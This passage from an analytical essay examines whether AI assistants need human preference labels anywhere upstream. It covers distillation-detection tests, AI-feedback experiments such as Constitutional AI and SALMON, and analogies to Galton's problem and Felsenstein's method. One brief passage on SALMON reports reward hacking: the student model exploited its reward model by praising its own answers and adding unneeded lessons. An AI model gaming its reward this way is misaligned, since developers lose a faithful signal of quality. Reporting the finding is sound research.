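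Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing for distillation itself, but a positive result shows only that the student was trained on marked text. The developer might have requested that text, bought it from a data vendor or collected it from web pages, although a small amount of stray text would probably leave a mark too weak to detect.

The test would probably not detect AI feedback at all. A judge that compares two answers may return only "1" or "2", which leaves almost no room for a mark. The student then trains on answers that it or another model wrote, not on the judge's text. If DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, as Anthropic alleges, a fingerprint in Claude's prose would be unlikely to reveal it.

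### When shared data looks like shared descent

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to establish how similar models are when their relationship is known. They gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens for each. The similarity of two models is the average, over all prompts, of

number of tokens on both lists / number of tokens on either list

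Two lists that share 13 tokens score 13/27, or 0.48, and two that share 7 score 7/33, or 0.21. Some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, so the team also reports a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between the models' lists for different prompts.

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
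| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None known | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared data but no weights were thus more alike than fine-tuned models and their own bases. But each of the first two rows has only three pairs, and the difference nearly disappears after correction. The three fine-tuned models are also unusual because they are students of DeepSeek-R1 and had been heavily retrained. Qwen2.5 32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 0.81.

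Shared data does seem to make models more similar, though. Models that other organisations trained on the same text as Pythia had corrected similarities to Pythia of 0.35 to 0.43, even with a different tokeniser or architecture. Unrelated models scored 0.15 on the same measure. Two companies that gather the same web pages could therefore produce similar models without either copying the other.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their method can identify a student's base model and its teacher. For five students of R1, the correct base was always among the two closest of 33 candidates. The teacher was much harder to identify. They measured how often 13 models had the same most likely first token as DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base and supplied some of R1's training data. R1's students did not stand out as a group. Two of them agreed with V3 on 85% of prompts, but so did InternLM, another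 Chinese model, and two Qwen3 models reached 86%.

The team did find a trace of the students' training when it could compare a student with the model it was built from. R1's Llama-based student agreed with V3 on 79% of prompts, while the original Llama model agreed on 69%. An outsider can make this comparison only if the developer has released the model from both before and after distillation, which companies that sell closed chatbots don't do.

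Anyone can run TokenPrint on open models. The main version uses a model's internal activity, but a version that uses only the top five predicted tokens distinguishes related models from unrelated ones about as well. Wu and colleagues recommend TokenPrint for finding relationships worth investigating, but say that a score doesn't prove a particular training history.

| Test | Who can run it | What they need | What else could cause a positive result |
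|---|---|---|---|
| Identity questions | Anyone | Chat access | Chatbot text on the web; hints in the prompts |
| Similarity of answers | Anyone | Chat access to both models | Similar data; questions with one natural answer |
| Control models | Anyone | Next-token queries to all the models | Similar data |
| Training order | The parent's developer, or anyone if the order is public | Training data in order; queries to the suspect or a lot of its text | Little except chance |
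| Planted fingerprint | The teacher's owner | A secret key and marks planted earlier; queries to the suspect | Marked text that arrived indirectly |
| TokenPrint | Anyone, for open models | The model's most likely next tokens | Similar data |

### Evidence that would separate preferences from skill

None of these five papers offers a way to separate inherited preferences from inherited skill. They test for descent, shared data or a teacher's text, and a model can show any of these without having inherited much human preference. A fingerprint in GPT-4's text could identify a model trained only on GPT-4's algebra solutions and miss one trained with GPT-4 only as a judge, although the second model would probably have inherited more of the preferences of OpenAI's annotators.

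Training records would be the most direct evidence. A complete record would list, for each stage, which model or person wrote the examples, who or what compared the answers, and where every reward model got its labels. For DeepSeek-V3, we would learn more from one entry naming the source of its preference data than from any of these tests. Providers' account logs are a poor substitute because they show what somebody requested but not what a developer did with the replies.

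An outsider can't tell whether a developer's records are complete, so an auditor would need access to the data and to saved versions of the model. The auditor could compare the model's preferences just before and just after it trained on a rival's outputs, as Wu and colleagues did with first tokens. Repeating that training stage without the rival's outputs would be more convincing but more expensive. If the two versions solved the same number of problems but differed in tone, hedging and refusals, the outputs had mainly supplied preferences.

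A teacher model's owner could also mark its preferences instead of its words. For example, Anthropic could choose 20 harmless matters of taste, such as whether an example should come before or after the rule it illustrates, and toss a coin for each to decide which option Claude favors when it compares otherwise equal answers. A model with no connection to Claude should match about 10 of the 20, and has about a 1 in 780 chance of matching at least 17. Because the mark is in Claude's choices, it could reach a student model that had received only Claude's verdicts.

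Such a test would still be indirect. If the planted tastes reached a student, Claude's other tastes probably did too, but some of those come from pretraining rather than from annotators. A company would also have to make its judge slightly arbitrary for every customer, or guess which customers were distilling. Planted marks work only for models trained afterwards, so the answer for V3 and R1 would still have to come from DeepSeek's own records.

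## Can a model be trained on AI feedback with no human labels upstream?

A model can probably be trained this way, at least to the standard of a 2023 chatbot. That year, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own judgements, and GPT-4 rated its answers above those of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, for which Meta had collected more than a million human preference labels. But nobody seems to have published a model made this way that competes with the best assistants of its time, and some of the best-known experiments with AI feedback had human labels upstream.

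To find human labels upstream, one has to check which model the training started from, where the prompts and example answers came from, what judged the answers, and what the judge was trained on.

### Human labels in the early experiments

The name "RL from AI Feedback" comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm:

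1. An assistant that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.
2. The same assistant criticised its answer against one of 16 written principles and revised it, repeating this up to four times.
3. Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers from the first assistant.
4. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a base model chose the less harmful answer according to one of the principles.
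5. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with people's choices about helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Constitutional AI's reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the labels. The first assistant, which wrote all the revisions, was also trained on human preferences. The paper discloses both uses of direct human feedback.

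The judge in step 4, by contrast, was a base model with no preference training. Bai and colleagues tested such models on 438 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The larger base models performed almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned before choosing, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match them. So a model can learn to recognise a harmful answer without annotators, presumably because people have written so much about what is cruel, illegal or dangerous. However, when the judge reasoned before choosing during training, Anthropic used the RLHF-trained assistant instead of a base model, because the assistant wrote better reasoning.

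Crowdworkers rated the final model as more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. The comparison probably overstated Constitutional AI's advantage, because Anthropic's earlier labels had rewarded evasive replies, but the company told the workers in this test to prefer answers that explained their objections.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback, using no human labels in the reward for the AI-feedback model. People preferred that model to one with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the human-feedback model. When people compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The AI-feedback model gave harmless replies 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the human-feedback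 model.

In these runs the largest PaLM 2 judged the smallest, so the student might simply have benefited from the larger model's knowledge. The team repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the student, and people still preferred the result to the fine-tuned baseline 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, they scored the student's answers with the same version of the model that training started from, and people preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

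The small judge matched human preferences on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, while the largest matched them on 78.0%. Even a judge as inaccurate as the small one can help train a model if its mistakes are mostly random.

These judges weren't base models, but their only further training was instruction tuning, so they were much less exposed to human preference labels than GPT-4. They may have had no preference labels upstream if people wrote all the answers in the instruction data, but if an RLHF-trained chatbot wrote some, the judges inherited its annotators' preferences.

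The only other use of human labels in these experiments was to choose the judge's prompt for each task. The team picked the version that agreed best with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. This let some information from human labels into the training, but only a little. Choosing one of the 11 prompts they tried for summaries conveys at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information, less than the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The best prompt agreed with people only 1.9 percentage points more often than the simplest one.

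### Learning to follow instructions from a base model

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used neither RLHF nor instruction-tuned models. They wrote 175 tasks with example answers, then showed the base version of GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 also wrote the answers. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and broken examples, leaving 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. No model judged the outputs, so this isn't AI feedback, but it shows what a base model can do without preference labels.

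A model can learn from its own output in this way because its answers depend on its prompt. GPT-3 is more likely to answer an instruction properly when it has just seen several examples of instructions with answers. Fine-tuning makes it behave that way without the examples. In the earlier derivation for imitation, this means that the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, and the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities. The teacher doesn't have to be very good. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were valid in every respect.

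On unfamiliar language tasks, the model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, trained on human-written examples, scored 40.8. On 252 new everyday instructions, people judged the self-taught model's answers acceptable about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001's. The later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better than both.

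The team also had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers in the training data, which made the resulting GPT-3 model 10% better. This gives a rough idea of how much using another model could help at the time, although text-davinci-003 had other advantages besides RLHF. Alpaca's developers also used answers from text-davinci-003 as training data.

A few months later, Sun, Shen and colleagues tried to avoid inherited feedback in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). They pointed out that models like Alpaca and Vicuna "indirectly inherit the dependence" on human supervision. They built their own chatbot, Dromedary, on Meta's largest LLaMA base model, which has 65 billion parameters.

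People supplied fewer than 300 lines of text, made up of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. In each worked example, the assistant noted which principles applied to a question and then answered it. With this material in its prompt, LLaMA generated about 260,000 answers to questions it had also generated. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA on the questions and answers, without the principles, worked examples or notes. This model's answers were too short, so the team prompted it to write longer answers and trained a final version on those.

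GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Vicuna had a fifth of Dromedary's parameters but had the advantage of being trained to imitate ChatGPT. On a test of truthfulness, 84% of Vicuna's answers were both true and informative, compared with 61% of Dromedary's.

Dromedary also picked up some of ChatGPT's habits, despite its developers' aim. The team took some of the principles from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and adapted 910 short examples from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary its own name. One of the five worked examples begins "As an AI language model" and gives September 2021 as the assistant's knowledge cutoff. ChatGPT used to give the same cutoff, and LLaMA's training data included later text, so whoever wrote the example probably had ChatGPT's replies in mind. Dromedary then began refusals with "As an AI language model" too. A few human-written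 examples can apparently spread the habits of another developer's model to a quarter of a million training answers, even if nobody collects that model's outputs.

### Models that judge their own answers

Later in 2023, much the same team added AI feedback to this approach. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work on AI feedback had mostly started from models already trained with RLHF, and asked whether AI feedback could replace RLHF completely. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on its own answers, much as they had trained Dromedary, using six worked examples.

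This fine-tuned model then judged pairs of its own answers. For each written principle, the team calculated

score = log P(judge picks A) − log P(judge picks B)

and averaged it over both orders of presentation. They trained a reward model that reads a few principles along with each answer, and the principle with the most decisive score determined the label. Suppose A beats B by 2.0 on conciseness but loses by 0.5 on honesty. If the training example includes both principles, A is the preferred answer. The team also reversed some principles at random, and if this example told the reward model to favour long-winded answers, the label would switch to B. The reward model therefore had to learn to follow the written principles instead of settling on one fixed idea of a good answer.

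This was useful when the student began to exploit the reward model. The student gave high-level advice without solving the problem, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary lessons after solving maths problems. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each habit. With RLHF, a developer would normally pay people to label fresh answers, as Meta did every week for Llama 2-Chat. People still gave feedback, since somebody had to read the answers and notice what was wrong, but they gave it in three instructions instead of thousands of labels.

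The finished model, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with 27,540 example answers and 1,418,091 preference labels, while Dromedary-2 needed 6 examples, 31 principles and no preference labels. This is the best evidence I know of that a model can learn from AI feedback with almost no human preference data upstream. I say "almost" because the six examples and the principles may have carried some of ChatGPT's habits, as the first Dromedary's did.

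The result is limited because GPT-4 awarded the scores, and in the same comparison ChatGPT scored 7.9 and GPT-4 scored 9.0. Zephyr did almost as well as Dromedary-2 with a tenth of the parameters. The two had different base models, and GPT-4 was also Zephyr's teacher, but the comparison suggests that inherited feedback was a very efficient way to get a high score.

Other researchers let a model judge its own answers after training it on a small amount of human data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant conversations, using the replies that volunteers had ranked highest. They used more of the volunteers' rankings to teach it to score answers. The model then repeatedly answered new prompts written by Llama 2-Chat, scored its answers and trained on the results. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about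 10% to about 20%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model kept improving without new human labels, but its training had drawn on human preference data.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a LLaMA model write instructions that existing web pages could answer, then select the best pairs for its own training. After two rounds, it beat every other LLaMA-based model trained without distillation on the Alpaca leaderboard. People had written both the web pages and the small set of examples it started from.

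### Preference pairs without a judge

ALMoST, from Kim and colleagues, is one of two methods from 2023 that produce preference labels without having a model judge the answers. Several LLaMA base models answer the same question, and the method ranks their answers on the assumption that a larger model with more examples in its prompt answers better than a smaller one with fewer. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot to Alpaca 55.0% of the time, and to Dolly 2.0, which was trained on answers written by Databricks employees, 58.5% of the time.

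RLCD, or reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, uses the same model twice. One prompt asks for, say, a harmless answer and the other for a harmful one, and the first answer automatically becomes the winner. The earlier calculation for pairs from a large and a small Qwen model applies here as well. These pairs train a reward of

r(y) = log[P(y | good prompt) / P(y | bad prompt)]

Suppose the model writes a polite answer 70% of the time under the good prompt and 30% under the bad one. When a pair contains one polite and one rude answer, the polite answer is preferred 84% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84. The preference comes from the model's knowledge of what "polite" means, and the researchers decide which qualities to ask for.

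With a base model from before ChatGPT, both methods can produce preference labels without an RLHF-trained teacher, but human feedback can still enter through the prompts. RLCD took its dialogue prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset, so they included earlier replies by Anthropic's assistants, some of which had been trained on human feedback. The training pairs don't reward the student for copying those replies, but a model tends to continue a conversation in the same tone.

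### Why older base models make a cleaner test

A base model used as a judge may have inherited human feedback if its pretraining text contains chatbot answers. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022 according to Meta's model card, so both models were pretrained on text from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some text by InstructGPT models could have reached the web by September 2022, but Visokay and colleagues' estimates suggest there was very little AI-written text of any kind before 2022.

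The web now contains far more AI-generated text, and some developers deliberately add synthetic text to pretraining. If somebody repeated the SALMON experiment with a 2026 base model and got an excellent assistant, we couldn't tell whether its standards came from human writing or from millions of ChatGPT answers. R1-Zero has the same problem, even though its rewards involved no preference labels.

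Some newer methods produce rewards without human preference labels. In TTRL (2025), a model answers a question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches its most common one, so it needs neither a judge nor an answer key. The method works best for questions with one short answer, such as competition mathematics, and the paper tests it on recent models, including Qwen2.5. Although the reward doesn't use human preferences, the starting model may already have learned them from its training text.

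Human votes helped shape the training data of even the older models. OpenAI took part of GPT-3's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and Meta sorted the Stack Exchange answers in LLaMA's data by their votes. These votes rated human writing, not model answers, so they aren't human preference data in the sense used here, and no AI developer asked for them. They may help explain why a base model can distinguish good answers from bad ones, though the text itself probably contributed far more.

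### Chatbots trained on old books

A model trained only on old text would avoid the problem of AI text on the web, and several groups have built such models to study history and forecasting. The largest in 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They first taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, whose regular structure makes them easy to turn into questions and answers.

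They then used a current assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare talkie's answers during preference training. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. So although talkie was trained on almost no text written after 1930, its behaviour as an assistant comes partly from Claude, and indirectly from Anthropic's annotators. The developers acknowledge that AI feedback makes this behaviour anachronistic. For example, a smaller version was "speaking in listicles" after this training.

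The model listing for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* mentions only an "LLM-as-a-judge", so readers would need the announcement to learn that the judge was Claude.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern influence out. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, and built its fine-tuning answers from passages in old documents. A program rejected any answer that used a word not found in its source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". They used no reinforcement learning. But Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and an AI judge helped choose which examples to keep.

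Human preferences have a much weaker route into TypewriterLM than into talkie. TypewriterLM saw Claude's questions but learned its answers from old books, and the judge could only favour some old passages over others. On 376 suitable prompts, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, another historical model, which had learned from answers that modern chatbots wrote freely. The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the two models could be equally good. But TypewriterLM is more than twice the size of GPT-1900, and GPT-4o-mini judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that training on old books works as well as training on a modern chatbot's answers.

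Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical base models as judges. If they do, and also replace Claude in the final round of conversations, that would be the cleanest test so far. A useful preliminary experiment is already possible, because they trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing. Having both base models judge the same answers to questions that made sense in 1930 would show how far modern text shifts a base model's preferences. The twin was also trained on decades of human writing that talkie wasn't, so not all of the shift would come from chatbot text.

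### How far the clean cases reach

The experiments with the least human labeling upstream produced models well behind the best of their day. GPT-3 trained on its own examples roughly matched text-davinci-001 but not that model's successors, and Dromedary-2 scored below ChatGPT. All of these models are far behind current assistants.

The evidence is incomplete and doesn't show that training with no human labels upstream must fail at the frontier. These were small research teams using the base models available to them, and they were competing with companies that had more data, more staff and often better base models. Measuring how much of the performance gap came from the missing labels would require a comparison with the same base model and similar effort on both sides, and nobody has run one. The closest is SALMON against Llama 2-Chat, in which GPT-4 judged the model without labels to be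 better.

Larger models also judge better. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge's agreement with human preferences on summaries rose from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0% with larger judge models, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. A much larger base model trained on clean text might therefore judge considerably better than Llama 2 could in 2023.

There are also reasons for doubt. Sharma and colleagues found that a stronger teacher's answers often help more than feedback, and a model that judges itself has no stronger teacher. Any consistent bias in its judgement also enters its training, and in SALMON people had to notice and correct the resulting habits. Perhaps a developer could correct such habits in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users by writing more principles, but no published experiment comes close to that scale.

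Leading developers also have little reason to try, because they already own human preference data. Smaller companies can buy a strong model's judgments cheaply. A strictly clean run would have to give up both sources. It would also have to either exclude recent web text or filter out the AI-written part, which nobody can do reliably. We should therefore expect few clean models near the frontier, whether or not they are possible.

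The table shows the audit for each experiment. "None known" in the last column means the chain has no documented human preference labels, with any remaining doubt noted.

| Experiment | Starting model | Prompts and examples | Judge | Human preference labels upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic base model | Human-written and generated prompts; revisions by an RLHF-trained assistant | Base model, or the RLHF-trained assistant in one version | Yes: 135,296 helpfulness labels, plus those behind the assistant |
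| Google's self-judging run (2024) | Instruction-tuned PaLM 2, smallest size | Dialogue prompts from Anthropic's dataset | The same model | Unclear: depends on PaLM 2's instruction data; labels helped choose judge prompts |
| Self-Instruct (2022) | GPT-3 base | 175 human-written tasks; the rest generated by GPT-3 | None | None known |
| Dromedary (2023) | LLaMA 65B base | Under 300 lines by people; 910 examples adapted from Vicuna's project | None | None directly; traces of ChatGPT's style |
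| SALMON (2023) | Llama 2 70B base | 6 worked examples, 31 principles, existing prompts | The same model after fine-tuning on its own answers | None known; possible traces of ChatGPT's style |
| Instruction Backtranslation (2023) | LLaMA base | Small seed set; human-written web pages | The same model after fine-tuning on the seed set | Unclear: depends on how people chose the seed set |
| ALMoST (2023) | LLaMA base | Human-written examples; generated prompts and answers | None: larger models with more examples win | None known |
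| RLCD (2023) | LLaMA base | Dialogue prompts from Anthropic's dataset | None: the good prompt's answer wins | None in the rewards; some in the models that wrote earlier replies |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | Llama 2 70B base | 3,200 highly ranked human conversations; prompts by Llama 2-Chat | The same model, taught with human rankings | Yes: OpenAssistant's rankings and Meta's labels for Llama 2-Chat |
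| talkie (2026) | Base model trained on pre-1931 text | Old reference books; chats with Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, through Claude |
| TypewriterLM (2026) | Base model trained on text up to 1913 | Answers from old documents; first instructions by Claude Opus | An AI judge, used only to select examples | Yes, through Claude's instructions, though probably with little effect |

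## Does variation among developers still show that human labels are optional?

Variation among developers still shows that a company can build a good assistant without collecting its own human preference labels. It is much weaker evidence that a company can build one without relying on anyone's labels, because those that collected none may have benefited from other companies' labels.

The contingency inference has four premises when written out in full:

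1. Some developers collect human preference labels for their assistants, and others collect none.
2. Developers in both groups get working assistants.
3. The developers are independent cases, so one that collects no labels gets no benefit from anyone else's.
4. If human preference labels were necessary, no developer could get a working assistant without benefiting from some.

The argument's conclusion is that human preference labels are not necessary. Zephyr and its successors support premises 1 and 2, at least for a modest standard of "working", and premise 4 is close to a definition of "necessary". Inherited feedback gives reason to doubt premise 3, which people tend to leave unstated. Without that premise, the step from "this developer collected no labels" to "this developer had no labels" is unsupported, and Zephyr shows that the first can be true while the second is false.

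### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to see which customs occurred together. Just over thirty of these peoples named parents after their children, so a man might be called "father of Mary". In fourteen of those, husbands also ceremonially avoided their wives' relatives. Roughly one in seven of all the peoples had the avoidance custom, so chance would give four or five overlaps (Tylor's figure was four). He took such excesses over chance as evidence of causes that operate on people everywhere.

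As Eff (2001) recounts in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*, the statistician Francis Galton was on the panel that heard Tylor's results, and he objected that two peoples may share a custom because one borrowed it from the other or because both inherited it from a common ancestor. According to Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) in *Parasites and politics*, Galton regarded such customs as duplicate copies of one original. Suppose ten of Tylor's fourteen peoples descended from a single people that had both customs. Their ten overlaps would count as one, leaving five independent overlaps in total, which is much weaker evidence that the customs are linked.

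AI developers have both kinds of connection. Zephyr's developers borrowed GPT-4's judgements directly. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 share a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, so both may reflect what Alibaba's annotators rewarded. The comparison with anthropology is an analogy, since none of these anthropologists was writing about AI.

Inherited feedback may also make the record of which developers had human labels wrong, because a developer listed as having none may have benefited from OpenAI's. Galton didn't raise this problem with Tylor's data. He accepted Tylor's record of who had which custom and questioned how many independent cases it contained.

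Cases that look unrelated may still not be independent. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures, choosing one from each group of closely related cultures. Eff tested 1,700 variables in this sample for remaining similarity between related cultures. About 44% of the variables showed significant similarity between geographical neighbours and 43% between peoples with related languages, whereas chance would produce about 10%. Picking one AI developer from each country could fail in the same way. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly trained on the outputs of Kimi, a Chinese model that US agencies say learned from GPT-4o.

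Ignoring the connections can produce badly wrong conclusions. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which one variable had no effect on another. A standard regression should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. It found one up to 77% of the time when neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other, and up to 36% of the time when culturally related nations did. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations with controls for both kinds of connection, and half of the results became compatible with no relationship.

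### Comparing close relatives

Biologists have a method for dealing with shared ancestry. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein (1985) imagined a study of brain and body size in eight species that are really four pairs of close relatives. An ordinary test treats the data as eight independent points, but there are only about four, because the two species in each pair are nearly identical. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. A regression on all 40 shows a significant relationship, although none exists within either group. The data contain "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points".

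A random sample would not solve this. If two species each give rise to 100 near-identical ones, a random sample of 50 from the 200 provides only about as much information as two species. Likewise, if ten developers all train base models on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, their ten successes are closer to one independent success than to ten.

Felsenstein's solution is to compare relatives with each other. Two sister species differ only because of what happened after they split, so the difference between them is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. He assumes that a trait drifts at random, with a variance that grows in proportion to time. For two sister species, each on a branch of length v, the difference X₁ − X₂ then has an average of zero and a variance of

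2v·s²

where s² is the rate at which the trait changes. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts them all on the same scale. Eight species in a symmetrical family tree give seven of these contrasts: four within pairs, two between the averages of neighbouring pairs, and one between the two halves of the tree. The biologist then checks whether contrasts in brain size go with contrasts in body size.

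The equivalent for AI is a pair of assistants built from the same model, one with human preference labels and one without. Lee and colleagues compared such a pair, using AI feedback in place of the human labels, and people liked the two assistants about equally. This suggests that Google didn't need human labels for the last stage of training. However, both assistants started from the same instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, so the comparison can't show whether Google needed any human labels that had already influenced that version. Similarly, comparing whales with bats can't show whether mammals need backbones, because both have them.

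Testing whether human labels are needed anywhere upstream would require a pair of models whose common ancestor had no exposure to such labels. The closest pair is probably Dromedary-2 and Llama 2-Chat, which share a base model from before ChatGPT. Dromedary-2, which was trained without labels, scored higher. But this is only one pair, the two teams differed in much else besides labels, and GPT-4, which gave the scores, was trained on human preferences.

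Felsenstein's method also requires a detailed family tree. Some reviewers of his paper found this "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simple method that didn't need one, but he had none. He suggested using only pairs that are clearly close relatives, which would discard at least half the data. The history of AI models is harder to reconstruct in one respect, because it isn't really a tree. A species normally has one parent species, whereas Tülu 3 learned from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and human volunteers. Cultures also borrow across branches, though *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* describes how much they do so as a matter of debate.

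Even with so little of the history known, treating developers as independent until someone proves otherwise is a strong assumption. Bromham and colleagues argue that an analysis of cultures that leaves out relatedness in effect assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. Similarly, treating every recent chatbot as an independent case assumes that years of ChatGPT's answers on the web made no difference to any of them.

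Felsenstein allowed one exception. Biologists can ignore a species' history when a trait responds almost instantly to current conditions, because the history then leaves no trace, but he doubted that this happens often. A developer could similarly argue that its own later training erased whatever its model inherited. That may be true of particular habits, such as the tendency to give long answers, which DeepSeek's length balancing could have removed. But it isn't a safe assumption in general, because Li and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences largely survived a second round of copying.

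### Three claims about necessity

"Human labels are necessary" can mean at least three things:

- Every developer must collect preference labels of its own.
- Every working assistant must have human preference labels somewhere upstream.
- Nothing else could ever have done the job of human preference data.

Zephyr is a counterexample to the claim that every developer must collect its own labels, and it would be one even if all its strengths came from OpenAI's annotators. Inherited feedback explains how Hugging Face managed without collecting labels. The claim about collecting one's own labels may be the only one of the three that matters to a start-up deciding whether to hire annotators.

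Many people who cite developers that train on AI feedback are disputing the claim that a working assistant needs human preference labels somewhere in its history. Only a working assistant with no such labels in its history would refute that claim. Zephyr and other models trained with GPT-4 or Claude as a teacher don't qualify, because they inherit human feedback from the teacher. Showing this inheritance rules them out as counterexamples, but it doesn't support the claim. The remaining counterexamples are assistants with no inherited human preference labels, such as Dromedary-2, and they count against the claim only for assistants of about the same quality.

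Even if every good assistant had inherited feedback from human preference labels, that wouldn't show that the labels were necessary. Every one of those assistants was probably also trained on Wikipedia, and few people would conclude that nobody could train an assistant without it. Developers use Wikipedia because it is good, free and easy to download, and they may use models trained on human preferences for much the same reasons.

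A single assistant that matched the best ones without any human labels upstream would show that such labels aren't necessary and that something else can replace them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much evidence inherited feedback takes away. Let N be the claim that human labels upstream are necessary for a working assistant, and suppose we start out undecided, giving N a probability of 0.5. Three developers with no labels of their own then succeed. We need the probability of success in each situation:

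- If N is false, a developer succeeds with probability 0.6.
- If N is true and the developer inherited human feedback, it also succeeds with probability 0.6.
- If N is true and the developer inherited nothing, it succeeds with probability 0.05.

Strictly, the last figure should be zero, but 0.05 allows for a flattering benchmark or for labels that nobody knew about. All of these inputs are invented. Bayes' rule gives the probability of N after the three successes:

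P(N | successes) = 0.5·P(successes | N) / [0.5·P(successes | N) + 0.5·P(successes | not N)]

If N is false, the probability of three successes is 0.6³ = 0.216, whether or not any developer inherited anything. The two factors of 0.5 cancel, so we only need to work out the probability of three successes if N is true.

If all three developers are known to be clean, that probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125. The result is 0.000125 / (0.000125 + 0.216), or about 0.0006, which practically refutes N.

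If all three are known to have inherited feedback, the probability is 0.6³ = 0.216, the same as if N were false. The posterior is then 0.216 / 0.432 = 0.5, which equals the prior.

More often, outsiders don't know whether a developer has inherited feedback. Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of having done so, independently of the others, as if each company had privately decided whether to use Claude as a judge. Under N, each developer then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. The probability that all three succeed is 0.325³ ≈ 0.0343, and the probability of N falls to about 0.14.

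Now suppose all three developers share a single 50% chance of having inherited enough human preference to matter, perhaps from chatbot answers on web pages they all trained on. Either all three inherited it or none did, so the probability of three successes under N is 0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.108. The probability of N falls only to about 0.33.

| What we know about the three developers | Probability of three successes if N is true | Probability of N afterwards |
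|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.000125 | 0.0006 |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of inheritance | 0.0343 | 0.14 |
| One 50% chance covers all three | 0.108 | 0.33 |
| All inherited feedback | 0.216 | 0.5 |

When the chances are separate, adding developers lowers N a lot, and ten successes would bring it down to about 0.002. When a single chance covers everyone, adding developers barely changes N, which stays at about a third after ten successes or a thousand. This is Galton's problem again, except that the cases are linked by uncertainty about one shared source rather than by a custom copied from one ancestor. One success from a developer known to be clean would lower N much more than a thousand of these linked successes, from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08.

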